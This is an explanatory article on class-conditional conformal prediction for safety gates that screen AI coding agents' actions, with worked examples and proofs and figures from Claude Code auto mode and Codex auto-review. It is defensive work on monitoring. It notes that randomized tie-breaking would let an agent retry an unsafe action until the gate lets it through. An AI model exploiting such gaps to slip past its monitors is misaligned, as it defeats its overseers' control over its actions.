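# Class-conditional conformal prediction for safety gates, and the problem of simulated calibration data

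## Safety gates, scores and error rates

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for limiting how often a predictive model goes wrong. The user compares the model's output on a new case with its output on a set of labelled examples, and keeps every answer that is plausible given those examples. The chance of excluding the right answer is then at most a level the user picks in advance. This holds even for bad models and small samples, provided that the examples and the new case are alike in a precise sense called exchangeability. In the class-conditional form of the method, each class of case has its own limit, so a low error rate on a common class cannot offset a high one on a rare class.

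A safety gate is a rule that allows an input or action, blocks it, or sends it to a person for review. Companies now put gates in front of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model runs commands, edits files and calls other services with little supervision. The dangerous actions a gate is meant to stop are rare, but conformal prediction needs examples of them to limit the error rate among them. Developers who lack enough real examples tend to generate artificial ones, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in determining how these affect the limit.

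### A gate in use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate of this kind in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In its original mode, the agent asked for permission before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of the prompts, often without paying much attention. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions instead. Reading files, or editing them inside the user's project, needs no check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a language model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to lean toward blocking. If this flags an action, the model checks it again, reasoning step by step. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system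 escalates to the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives August 14, 2026 as the date when auto mode would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

OpenAI has a comparable gate for its own coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gate's workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent needs no permission. A separate agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7.

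The quick check in Claude Code returns yes or no, and Anthropic publishes no number behind that result. Many other detectors give each case a risk score, a number that is higher for more suspicious cases, and conformal methods start from such a score. A threshold turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.7, the gate stops every action that scores 0.7 or more and allows the rest. "Stops" here means either blocking an action or holding it for a person.

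### Ten thousand actions

Suppose that an agent attempts 10,000 actions, that 200 of them are unsafe, and that the gate sorts them as follows.

| | Allowed | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Safe actions | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| All actions | 9,330 | 670 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases reaching the gate that are unsafe, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of unsafe cases that the gate allows, here 20 in 200, or 10%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of safe cases that the gate stops, here 490 in 9,800, or 5%.

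How safe a gate looks depends on the denominator. A developer could truthfully report that 99.8% of the allowed actions were safe (9,310 of 9,330), even though the gate let through one in ten unsafe actions. The overall error rate can also mislead. This gate makes 510 mistakes in 10,000 decisions (5.1%), while a gate that allowed everything would make only 200 (2%) but miss every unsafe action.

Prevalence mostly affects the people who review what the gate stops. Of the 670 stopped actions, 180 are unsafe, or a little over a quarter. If only 20 actions in 10,000 were unsafe and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, reviewers would see 18 unsafe actions and 499 false alarms, so about 97% of the actions they reviewed would be harmless. Reviewers who see so few unsafe actions may well start approving by reflex. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each encountered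 one planted dangerous command during a coding session. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of them.

For a given detector, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The two stages of auto mode show a similar tradeoff. On real data, Anthropic found that the quick check alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and stopped 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

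These percentages rest on very different amounts of evidence. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, but misses on only 52 real actions. Real examples of dangerous actions are scarce because an agent has to attempt one in an actual session and somebody has to catch and label it. Anthropic also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and the full system missed 5.7% of them. That is a third of the rate on real actions, but the two sets also differ in subject, so the gap cannot all come from the attempts being artificial. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also measured safety on synthetic cases because the company's internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones.

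### Why a tuned threshold is an estimate

Developers ordinarily set a threshold by collecting a validation set, a group of labelled cases for adjusting a system before its release, and moving the threshold until the error rate on that set looks acceptable. If the set contains 20 unsafe actions and the chosen threshold misses two, the observed miss rate is 10%. But a gate with a true miss rate of 15% would miss two or fewer in about 40% of such samples, and a gate with a true miss rate of 20% would do so in about 20%. The observed rate also tends to understate the true rate because the developer chose the threshold partly for how well it happened to do on those 20 cases. More examples reduce the uncertainty slowly. If Anthropic's 17% represents nine misses in 52, a standard 95% confidence interval still runs from about 9% to 30%.

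In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured how far a phishing filter's false-alarm rate can drift from the rate its threshold was tuned for. They assembled 39,935 public emails and scored them with three detectors. One was BERT, a small language model that they trained for the task. The other two were the general-purpose models Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they asked for the probability that an email was phishing. They chose thresholds to give a false-alarm rate of 1% on a validation set. On 3,911 legitimate test emails, the rate was 0.8% for BERT, 1.5% for GPT-4o and 4.0% for Claude.

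The result for Claude is more likely due to its coarse scores than to bad luck in sampling. The validation set held 1,705 legitimate emails, so sampling can hardly explain the result. Claude gave only 11 different values across the whole collection, so many legitimate emails share each value, and a threshold set at one of those values stops every email that has it. BERT gave 1,176 different values and did not have this problem. A tuned threshold can therefore miss its target for reasons that a larger validation set would not fix.

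### Calibrated probabilities

A common suggestion is to adjust the scores so that they work as probabilities. A detector is well calibrated in this sense if, for example, 70% of the actions it scores at 70% turn out to be unsafe. This property is useful, but it is not a bound on an error rate.

In the running example, suppose a detector gives 100 of the 10,000 actions a score of 0.7, and 70 of those are unsafe. It gives the other 9,900 a score of 0.013, and 130 of those, or 1.3%, are unsafe, so both scores are calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate stops the 100 high-scoring actions but misses 130 of the 200 unsafe ones, a miss rate of 65%. Calibration doesn't guarantee a low miss rate because it describes actions that share a score, while the miss rate is computed over all unsafe actions, whatever their score.

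Someone who knew that the probabilities were exactly right could calculate the 65% from the number of actions that received each score, without any labels. In practice, developers fit the probabilities to a finite sample, so any miss rate derived from them is also an estimate.

Bista and colleagues tried the two standard methods for recalibrating scores. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by one fitted number before converting them into probabilities. Isotonic regression replaces the scores with a fitted step function that never decreases. Neither gives a finite-sample guarantee for the error rate at a threshold, meaning one that holds for the number of examples available. For Claude, both left the false-alarm rate at 4.0%, because neither changes the order of the scores or separates equal scores. A conformal threshold, computed from 2,000 other legitimate emails, lowered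 the rate to 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam that the filter caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%.

### Conformal prediction and its terms

The method grew out of work at Royal Holloway, University of London. In a 1996 lecture, republished in *Machine learning* (2025), Gammerman complained that classifiers drew a line between two classes and left no grey area near it to express doubt. In *Learning by Transduction* (1998), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik attached a measure of confidence to each prediction and proved that the chance of a prediction being both wrong and made with at least 95% confidence is at most 5%. If few predictions reach that confidence, the error rate among them can exceed 5%. The researchers' own classifier made five errors on 100 handwritten digits, compared with one for a standard classifier, so they kept the standard predictions and added the confidence measure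 to them. In 2003, Vovk and colleagues introduced the Mondrian form, which calibrates separately within each category of case. It was named in tribute to the painter Piet Mondrian, according to *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field. The first book on the subject was *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer.

Most applications today use the split form of the method, in which the developer divides the labelled data into two parts. One part trains the detector, and the other, the calibration set, is kept out of training and used to set the threshold. A detector usually does better on cases it was trained on than on new ones, so a threshold set on training cases would be too optimistic. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a user loses the guarantee even by comparing two models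 on the calibration set and keeping the one with the lower error. The safe order is to train the detector, make all the choices, freeze the result and only then calibrate on fresh cases.

For a new action, the method computes a nonconformity score for each possible label, which measures how badly that label fits the case. A low risk score, for example, fits badly with the label "unsafe". The method removes a label if it fits worse than the labels of nearly all the calibration cases. This comparison depends only on the ranks of the nonconformity scores. The remaining labels form the prediction set. With two labels, the set can be "safe" alone, "unsafe" alone, both, or neither. If the set contains both, the risk score rules out neither label, and a gate might then refer the action to a person.

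Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. Write X for the new case, Y for its true label, C(X) for the prediction set, and α (alpha) for the error rate that the user is willing to accept. The basic guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

With α at 0.1, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This is marginal coverage, an average over all classes together, and for a gate it can be nearly worthless. A rule that answered "safe" for each of the 10,000 actions would have a coverage of 98% and would be wrong about all 200 unsafe ones. Class-conditional coverage asks for the same probability within each true class:

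P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = unsafe) ≥ 1 − α, and likewise for safe actions.

If the gate allows an action only when the prediction set does not contain the label "unsafe", then 90% coverage among unsafe actions means a miss rate of at most 10%. To get that coverage, the developer computes a separate threshold for each class.

Conformal prediction's guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Formally, reordering the cases does not change their joint distribution. Suppose a developer shuffles a log of 10,000 actions, labels the first 1,000 and treats the next one as new. The shuffle makes every order of these 1,001 actions equally likely, so the assumption holds even though the draws are not independent, since each draw changes which actions remain. Textbooks often introduce the method under the stronger assumption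 of independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which implies exchangeability.

The exchangeability assumption fails when new cases come from a different source than the calibration data. Bista and colleagues calibrated their BERT filter on legitimate mail from the energy company Enron and tested it on legitimate mail from SpamAssassin, a public collection for testing spam filters. They aimed for a false alarm rate of 1% but got 2.1%. When the calibration mail also came from SpamAssassin, the rate was 1.1%. The numbers are small, about 17 false alarms against 9 in 801 emails, and the Claude filter stayed under 1% when they calibrated on either source and tested on the other. The error rate can stay within its limit when exchangeability fails, but this is no longer guaranteed.

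## How ranks give a finite-sample guarantee

If 99 calibration cases and one new case are exchangeable, the new case's nonconformity score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. Split conformal prediction uses this to set a threshold that the new case's score has a known chance of exceeding.

### The procedure

The developer starts with a trained detector, n labelled calibration cases and a chosen error rate α, and then takes four steps:

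1. Freeze the scorer, meaning both the detector and the formula that turns its output into a nonconformity score.
2. Compute the nonconformity score of each calibration case for its true label.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new case, compute the nonconformity score of every possible label, and keep each label that scores no higher than the threshold.

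The developer can choose the formula in step 1. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) starts with one minus the probability that the model gives to the label. For a gate whose risk score r runs from 0 to 1, this makes the nonconformity score r for the label "safe" and 1 − r for the label "unsafe". An unsafe action with a risk score of 0.9 has a nonconformity score of 0.1, while a safe action with the same risk score has a nonconformity score of 0.9.

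With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. The threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores, so four calibration cases score higher. If the threshold is 0.62, three new actions might have the following results.

| Risk score | Nonconformity of "safe" | Nonconformity of "unsafe" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | safe |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | safe, unsafe |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | unsafe |

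Any action with a risk score between 0.38 and 0.62 keeps both labels. A detector that separated the classes better would have a lower threshold, which would narrow this range. If the threshold fell below 0.5, no action would keep both labels. At a threshold of 0.40, for example, actions with risk scores between 0.40 and 0.60 would keep neither.

The 99 calibration cases include both safe and unsafe actions, so the coverage is marginal. The same argument applies when all the cases belong to one class.

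### The proof

The proof uses only the new case's score for its true label. That label is unknown when the gate runs, but the prediction set contains it if and only if its score is no higher than the threshold. The scores of the wrong labels affect only the size of the set.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and one new case, and each has a nonconformity score for its true label. Because the cases are exchangeable and the frozen scorer applies the same formula to all of them, the 100 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so each rank has a probability of 1/100.

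The threshold is the 95th smallest score among the 99 calibration cards, but the guarantee depends on the new score's rank among all 100. If the new score is below the threshold, at most 94 calibration scores are smaller, so its rank is at most 95. If it is above the threshold, at least 95 are smaller, so its rank is at least 96. The set therefore contains the true label exactly when the new score is among the 95 lowest, which has probability 95/100.

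For any n and α, the same reasoning gives

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k / (n + 1).

Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this fraction is at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than one to k, so the fraction is also less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Without ties, then,

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

For example, with three calibration scores and α = 0.25, k = 4 × 0.75 = 3, so the threshold is the largest of the three. If these scores and the new score are all different, the four can come in 24 orders, and the new score is the largest in six of them. The prediction set misses the true label in those six orders, a quarter of the total.

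The guarantee is called finite-sample because it holds exactly for the number of cases the developer has, whether that is 19 or a million. Many other statistical guarantees are approximations that improve as the sample grows. The upper limit matters because a method that kept every label would satisfy the lower one. Angelopoulos and colleagues observe that a poor model still leads to large prediction sets, but no larger than its errors require.

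*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) stresses that the coverage probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the one threshold a developer deploys may cover more or less than 95% of new cases.

### Where the extra one comes from

The formula ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ uses n + 1 because the new case also has a rank. A developer who wants 95% coverage might instead use ⌈n(1 − α)⌉, taking the score that 95% of the calibration cases fall at or below. With 20 calibration cases, that is the 19th smallest score. But the new score can take any of 21 ranks, and only the lowest 19 are covered, so coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%, and the error rate is 9.5%, nearly twice the 5% the developer wanted.

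The table compares the two rules for α = 0.05, assuming no ties.

| Calibration cases (n) | k with the extra one | Coverage | k with the shortcut | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19 (no such score) | 100% | 18 | 94.7% |
| 19 | 19 | 95.0% | 19 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 20 | 95.2% | 19 | 90.5% |
| 50 | 49 | 96.1% | 48 | 94.1% |
| 99 | 95 | 95.0% | 95 | 95.0% |
| 100 | 96 | 95.0% | 95 | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 95.0% | 950 | 94.9% |

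At 19 and 99 cases, both rules give the same score because of rounding. The difference hardly matters with 1,000 cases, but it can matter for developers with few examples of dangerous actions, as in the top rows of the table.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive the correction from the error rate on the calibration set. Call a calibration case an error if its score is above the threshold. The shortcut chooses the lowest threshold at which errors/n is at most α. The conformal rule chooses the lowest threshold at which

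(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

In effect, the developer counts the new case as an error in advance. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the developer can allow four errors among them, because (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. With 20 cases, the developer can allow none, because one error would give 2/21, or about 0.095.

With 18 cases, k is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, rounded up to 19, but a list of 18 scores has no 19th. Even the largest score would cover only 18 of the 19 possible ranks, or 94.7%, so the convention is to make the threshold infinite and keep every label. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) adds infinity to the list of calibration scores before taking the k-th smallest, which makes the threshold infinite when k is n + 1 without needing a separate rule.

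When a calibration set has n cases and n + 1 < 1/α, the prediction set for every action contains both "safe" and "unsafe" (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025, *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*). This happens with fewer than 19 cases at α = 0.05 and fewer than 99 at α = 0.01. The guarantee still holds, but a gate that refers actions with both labels to a person would refer every action.

### The conformal p-value

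The same decision can start from the new case instead of the threshold. For each possible label y of a new case x, with nonconformity score s(x, y), the conformal p-value is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x, y)) / (n + 1).

A low p-value means the label fits the new case worse than the true labels fit almost all the calibration cases. The method keeps a label if its p-value is above α and removes it otherwise.

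The action with a risk score of 0.30 in the earlier example has a nonconformity score of 0.70 for "unsafe". If two of the 99 calibration scores are 0.70 or more, the p-value is (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03, which is below 0.05, so the method removes the label. The threshold of 0.62 gave the same result, and the two rules always agree. Five calibration scores, including the threshold itself, are at or above 0.62, so a label that scores exactly 0.62 has a p-value of 0.06 and is kept. At most four are at or above any higher score, so a label with a higher score has a p-value of 0.05 or less and is removed.

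For the true label, the probability that p is at most α is no more than α, which is the coverage guarantee in another form. The threshold becomes infinite when α is below 1/(n + 1), because p can never be smaller than that. With 18 calibration cases, the smallest possible p is 1/19, or about 0.053, so no label can be excluded at α = 0.05.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this quantity is the p-value of a permutation test, which compares the data in their actual order with the same data in other orders. The hypothesis under test is that the new case, with label y attached, is exchangeable with the calibration cases. The extra one in the numerator counts the new case, which always scores at least as high as itself. They report that statisticians who compared their data with a random sample of the possible orders commonly left out the extra one until 2010, when Phipson and Smyth pointed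 out that this could push the rate of false positives far above its intended limit.

A p-value of 0.03 for "unsafe" does not mean that the action has a 3% chance of being unsafe. Bista and colleagues make the same point about their phishing filter, whose p-values compare an email with legitimate mail only. The p-value formula does not include the prevalence of unsafe actions, which is needed to calculate the probability that a particular action is unsafe.

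### Ties

The proof assumed that no two scores were equal, but a detector that rounds its output will produce many equal scores. With ties, the upper limit on coverage is no longer guaranteed, but the lower limit still holds because the method keeps any label whose score equals the threshold.

Suppose a detector gives scores in steps of 0.1. Among the 100 cards, 88 have a score of 0.3 or less, ten have 0.4, and two have a higher score. The score with rank 95 is 0.4, so the threshold is 0.4, and the set contains the true label whenever the new card is one of the 98 that score 0.4 or less. Coverage is therefore 98% instead of 95%. A threshold of 0.3 would lower it to 88%, below the target, and no threshold gives coverage between 88% and 98%. The drawback of the extra coverage is that wrong labels that score 0.4 also stay in the set, so more actions end up with both labels.

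The upper limit on coverage depends on how many scores are tied. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) derives a limit of 1 − α + d/(n + 1), where d is the size of the largest group of tied scores that can fall at the threshold. Without ties, d is 1, which gives the earlier limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead take the earlier limit and add the probability that the new score ties with any calibration score, which can give a much looser limit. If each score appeared on exactly two of the 100 cards, actual coverage would be 96% and the limit based on group size would be 97%. The new score would be certain to tie, so the limit from Angelopoulos and colleagues would exceed 100%.

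A developer who wants exactly 95% can break ties at random. In the example, the method would keep a label that scores 0.4 with a probability of 0.7, and coverage would be 88% + 0.7 × 10% = 95%. The general rule draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for the new case and computes

p(y) = (number of calibration scores > s(x, y) + U × (1 + number equal to s(x, y))) / (n + 1).

*Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) credits this kind of randomization to the 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues, which calls predictors that use it "smoothed". The randomization removes the excess coverage caused by rounding and ties. This helps researchers compare methods, because otherwise one method may produce larger sets than another only because of rounding. Bashari and colleagues suggest a simpler approach of adding a tiny random amount to every score so that no two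 are equal. This eliminates ties, but k is still rounded.

With randomization, the gate may treat identical actions differently. Bista and colleagues kept their filter deterministic for this reason, accepting that it would stop fewer malicious emails than its limit on false alarms allowed. Randomization could cause a worse problem for a gate in front of an agent, because the agent could retry an unsafe action until it gets through. Suppose the gate allows an action only when it has removed the label "unsafe", and an unsafe action ties at the threshold as in the example. Each attempt has a 30% chance of getting through, so an agent that tried the action five times, with a new random draw each time, would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer could store the draw for each action, but a slightly reworded command might get a new one. Angelopoulos and Bates note that practitioners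 usually skip the randomization, which seems the better default for a safety gate.

### What the proof assumes

The proof doesn't use the accuracy of the detector or the shape of the score distribution, so the guarantee holds even if the detector produces pure noise. Suppose the risk score is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the action. With a large calibration set and α = 0.05, the threshold will be close to 0.95. About 90% of actions then have risk scores between 0.05 and 0.95 and keep both labels. The other 10% keep one label, which is wrong half the time overall. Coverage is 95%, as guaranteed, but the label sets give no information about any action. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the score function, even though the guarantee always holds.

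The guarantee requires that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable, and that the developer fix the scorer without using any of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues combine these conditions by requiring that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable given the training data. This holds if the training data are independent of the other cases, or if the developer splits a single exchangeable pool into a training part and a calibration part before looking at it.

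A developer can train a detector on any data, including old logs, public datasets or artificial attacks, without affecting the guarantee, provided that the calibration cases are exchangeable with the actions the gate will screen. Artificial training data may produce a worse detector, and so larger prediction sets, but coverage will still be at least 1 − α.

### Calibrating on the training cases

Reusing training cases for calibration breaks the second condition. For example, suppose a detector stores 99 labelled actions and gives any action the label of the most similar stored one, with a risk score of 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". Suppose also that it labels 80% of new actions correctly.

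If the developer calibrates on the same 99 actions, the detector finds each of them in storage and copies the correct label. All 99 nonconformity scores are 0, so the threshold is 0. For a new action, the method keeps only the detector's predicted label, which is correct 80% of the time. The error rate is therefore 20%, not the 5% the developer asked for.

With 99 fresh cases, the detector would mislabel about 20, and each of those would have a nonconformity score of 1. The 95th smallest score would almost certainly be 1, so the method would keep both labels for every action. Keeping both labels is useless for making decisions, but it is the correct result for a detector that is wrong a fifth of the time and whose output doesn't show which labels are wrong.

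The stored cases always score 0, while the new case scores 1 whenever the detector is wrong. The new case is therefore more likely than any other to have the highest score, so its possible ranks are no longer equally likely. Most detectors memorize less completely than this one, so the shortfall in coverage would usually be smaller. But a developer who has only the training scores cannot tell how large it is.

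Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, instead adds the new case to the training data with a trial label, trains the detector on everything, and compares the new case's score with the others. It then repeats this for every other possible label. When the trial label is the true one, the detector has been trained on the new case just as it has on the rest, so the scores are exchangeable again, provided that the training procedure does not depend on the order of the cases. The copying detector would store the new action with each trial label in turn and give it a score of 0 both times, so the method would keep both labels.

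Full conformal prediction uses every labelled case for both training and calibration, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe as statistically more efficient. The split form divides the cases between the two, which is a serious drawback when unsafe examples are scarce. But the full form would have to retrain the detector twice for every action that reached the gate, once with the action labelled "safe" and once with it labelled "unsafe". That would be impractical for most gates. The split form trains the detector once and then only compares each new score with a stored threshold.

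## Separate thresholds for separate classes

So far the threshold has come from safe and unsafe actions pooled together. When only 2% of actions are unsafe, nearly all the calibration scores come from safe actions, so those scores largely determine the threshold.

In the first example, 200 of the 10,000 actions are unsafe. For 90% marginal coverage, the prediction sets must contain the true label for 9,000 actions. A method can meet this target by covering 9,000 of the 9,800 safe actions, or about 91.8%, and none of the unsafe ones.

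### How high the error rate in one class can go

Suppose a class makes up a share p of all cases. Write e for the error rate within the class and f for the error rate among all other cases. The overall error rate is then

p × e + (1 − p) × f ≤ α.

The second term cannot be negative, so p × e is at most α, and

e ≤ α / p.

Marginal coverage limits the error rate in a class to α/p, where p is the class's share of the data. The class reaches this limit when every error falls inside it. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.02, the limit is 500%, which restricts nothing, because marginal coverage restricts a class's error rate only if p is larger than α. Even then, if 10% of actions were unsafe and α were 0.05, the prediction sets for up to half of the unsafe actions could omit the true label.

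A developer could use the same inequality in reverse. To keep the error rate among unsafe actions at 10% with a single threshold, the developer can set α to 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Barber, Candès and colleagues prove this for any subgroup with a known minimum share in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), but they consider it a poor solution because the prediction sets become so large. The gate's threshold would have to cover 99.8% of all actions, and with an imperfect detector, most actions would probably keep both labels. The developer would also need at least 499 calibration cases for a finite threshold.

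The bound α/p describes the worst case. How close a real detector comes to it depends on how the nonconformity scores differ between classes. A single threshold would cover both classes equally well if their scores had the same distribution, but the distributions usually differ, and the rare class tends to be covered less often. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments on unbalanced data in which a single threshold covered the majority class too often and the minority class too rarely. In the paper's own test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a target of 90% gave 89.8% coverage overall, but the prediction sets contained the right label for 99.2% of the flamingos and only 50.8% of the water jugs.

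Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, measured the effect on a spam filter. He randomly divided a public collection of 4,601 messages into 2,602 for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and repeated this eight times with α = 0.05. With one threshold, the average error rate was 3.64% for legitimate mail and 9.06% for spam, about two and a half times as high, even though the classes were fairly balanced. Spam made up roughly 39% of the messages, so the bound would have permitted an error rate of almost 13% on spam. With a separate threshold for each class, the rates were 5.10% for legitimate mail and 5.15% for spam.

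### The Mondrian algorithm

Separate thresholds need only a small change to the procedure. The developer freezes the scorer as before and then does the following:

1. Divide the calibration set by true label. Let n_y be the number of cases with label y.
2. Choose an error rate α_y for each label. The rates can differ.
3. Sort the nonconformity scores within each class and take the k_y-th smallest as that class's threshold, where k_y = ⌈(n_y + 1)(1 − α_y)⌉. If k_y is larger than n_y, the threshold is infinite.
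4. For a new case, compute the nonconformity score of each possible label and compare it with the threshold for that label. Keep "unsafe" if its score is no higher than the unsafe threshold, and keep "safe" if its score is no higher than the safe threshold.

Suppose the calibration set has 999 safe actions and 39 unsafe ones, and α is 0.05 for both. Then k is 950 for safe actions and 38 for unsafe ones. Say the 950th smallest safe score is 0.35 and the 38th smallest unsafe score is 0.80. Pooling all 1,038 cases gives k = 988. If the 988th smallest score is 0.40, that is the pooled threshold. Say the 50 actions that score above it are 32 safe ones and 18 unsafe ones.

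With the same nonconformity scores as before (r for "safe" and 1 − r for "unsafe", where r is the risk score), the two methods give these results.

| Risk score | One threshold (0.40) | Separate thresholds (safe 0.35, unsafe 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | safe | safe |
| 0.30 | safe | safe, unsafe |
| 0.50 | neither | unsafe |
| 0.70 | unsafe | unsafe |

The pooled threshold covers 95% of the calibration cases but excludes the true label for 18 of the 39 unsafe ones, or 46%. The separate threshold for the unsafe class excludes it for only one. The drawback is that an action with a fairly low risk score, like the one in the second row, now keeps both labels. This detector gives some unsafe actions scores that low, so a gate meant to catch 95% of unsafe actions cannot pass such an action as safe.

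The p-value version changes in the same way, because each label is now compared only with calibration cases that carry it:

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration cases with label y and score ≥ s(x, y)) / (n_y + 1).

The method keeps a label y if its p-value p(y) is above α_y. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) also breaks ties at random when computing the p-values, which makes the error rate in each class exactly the chosen α_y.

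Choosing a different error rate for each class makes sense when some mistakes do more harm than others. Vovk gives the example of a spam filter, where losing a legitimate message usually does more harm than letting spam through. For a gate in front of an agent, letting an unsafe action through may well do more harm than blocking a safe one. A developer might accept a 2% error rate for unsafe actions and 10% for safe ones, if there are enough unsafe examples to support the lower figure. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, point out that each category can also have its own nonconformity measure, so one detector could supply the scores for "unsafe" and another the scores for "safe".

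### Why the guarantee holds within each class

The proof applies the earlier rank argument to one class at a time. Suppose the new action is in fact unsafe, and consider only the arrangements of the data that keep unsafe cases in the same positions. In the example, these are the positions of the 39 unsafe calibration cases and the new case.

All reorderings of the full data are equally likely, and swapping unsafe cases with one another leaves the pattern of labels unchanged, so the 40 unsafe cases are still exchangeable after the labels are fixed. If no two scores are equal, the new action's score is equally likely to have any of the 40 ranks. It is within the threshold when its rank is 38 or lower, which has probability 38/40, or 95%.

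For any class, the same reasoning gives

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) = k_y / (n_y + 1) ≥ 1 − α_y.

Ties can raise the probability but not lower it. The number of unsafe cases in a random calibration set varies, but the inequality holds for every possible number, so it also holds on average.

The gate does not require the true label, because it tests "unsafe" against the unsafe threshold for every action. If the action is unsafe, this test compares it fairly with other unsafe actions, which is all the proof requires. If the action is safe, the result affects the size of the prediction set but not its coverage, which depends on the test for "safe".

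Class-conditional coverage also implies marginal coverage. If 95% of the safe actions and 95% of the unsafe ones keep their true labels, then so do 95% of all actions.

### Labels and known groups

The method is called Mondrian because it divides the space of cases into blocks, which do not have to be defined by the true labels. A developer could also calibrate separately for each tool the agent calls, each group of users or each type of argument. This information is available before the gate classifies an action, so the gate can look up the new action's group and test both labels against that group's threshold.

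In Vovk's spam data, a single threshold gave an error rate of 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% for messages with many. These groups are known in advance because a filter can count the dollar signs, so it could pick the right threshold for each message directly. The label, "spam" or "legitimate", has to be predicted, so the filter must test each possible label in turn.

The two kinds of category lead to different guarantees. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are shell commands and that 50 of these are unsafe. A threshold for shell commands with α = 0.05 limits errors to 5% of the group on average, or 50 in 1,000, and those 50 could be all the unsafe commands. The bound α/p also applies within the group, where it equals 0.05/0.05, or 100%. To limit the miss rate for shell commands, the developer has to combine the two kinds of category and compute a threshold from unsafe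 shell commands alone.

Crossing categories, such as safety label and tool, leaves few examples in each group. If 40 unsafe actions are spread evenly over eight tools, each tool has five, but a finite threshold at α = 0.05 requires at least 19. The gate could then never remove "unsafe" from any action's prediction set. Developers can pool similar categories, though this weakens the guarantee somewhat.

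The grouping rule must also be fixed before calibration. The proof requires that swapping two cases in the same group leaves the groups unchanged, and this can fail if the developer draws the boundaries after looking at the calibration scores. Azizi (2026), in *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities*, therefore chooses all cut-points on a separate set of data. His models predict a number from sources such as tables, text and images, and one of his methods groups cases by which sources are missing. In the hardest of his tests, recalibrating on cases with the same sources missing raised coverage by up to 19.5 percentage points.

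*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* reports a less encouraging result. It used the answers of 4,591 Americans to predict how they rated the likely impact of AI on a five-point scale. The respondents were divided by race and education into 12 groups, each with between 32 and 355 calibration cases. For the strongest predictor, with a 90% coverage target and one threshold for all groups, the gap in coverage between the best- and worst-covered groups in a test set averaged 13.5 percentage points. With a separate threshold for each group, the gap averaged 14.7 points, and the prediction sets were slightly larger.

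This does not contradict the guarantee, which limits only how far coverage can fall. The study's measure also counts excess coverage as part of the gap, and much of the gap is sampling noise in small test groups. Averaged over 100 random splits, coverage with one threshold ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3% between groups. Separate thresholds raised coverage of the worst-covered group to 92.5%. That overshoot is a fault if the aim is to treat groups equally, but for a gate meant to keep every group above a minimum, it is an improvement, although it requires larger prediction sets.

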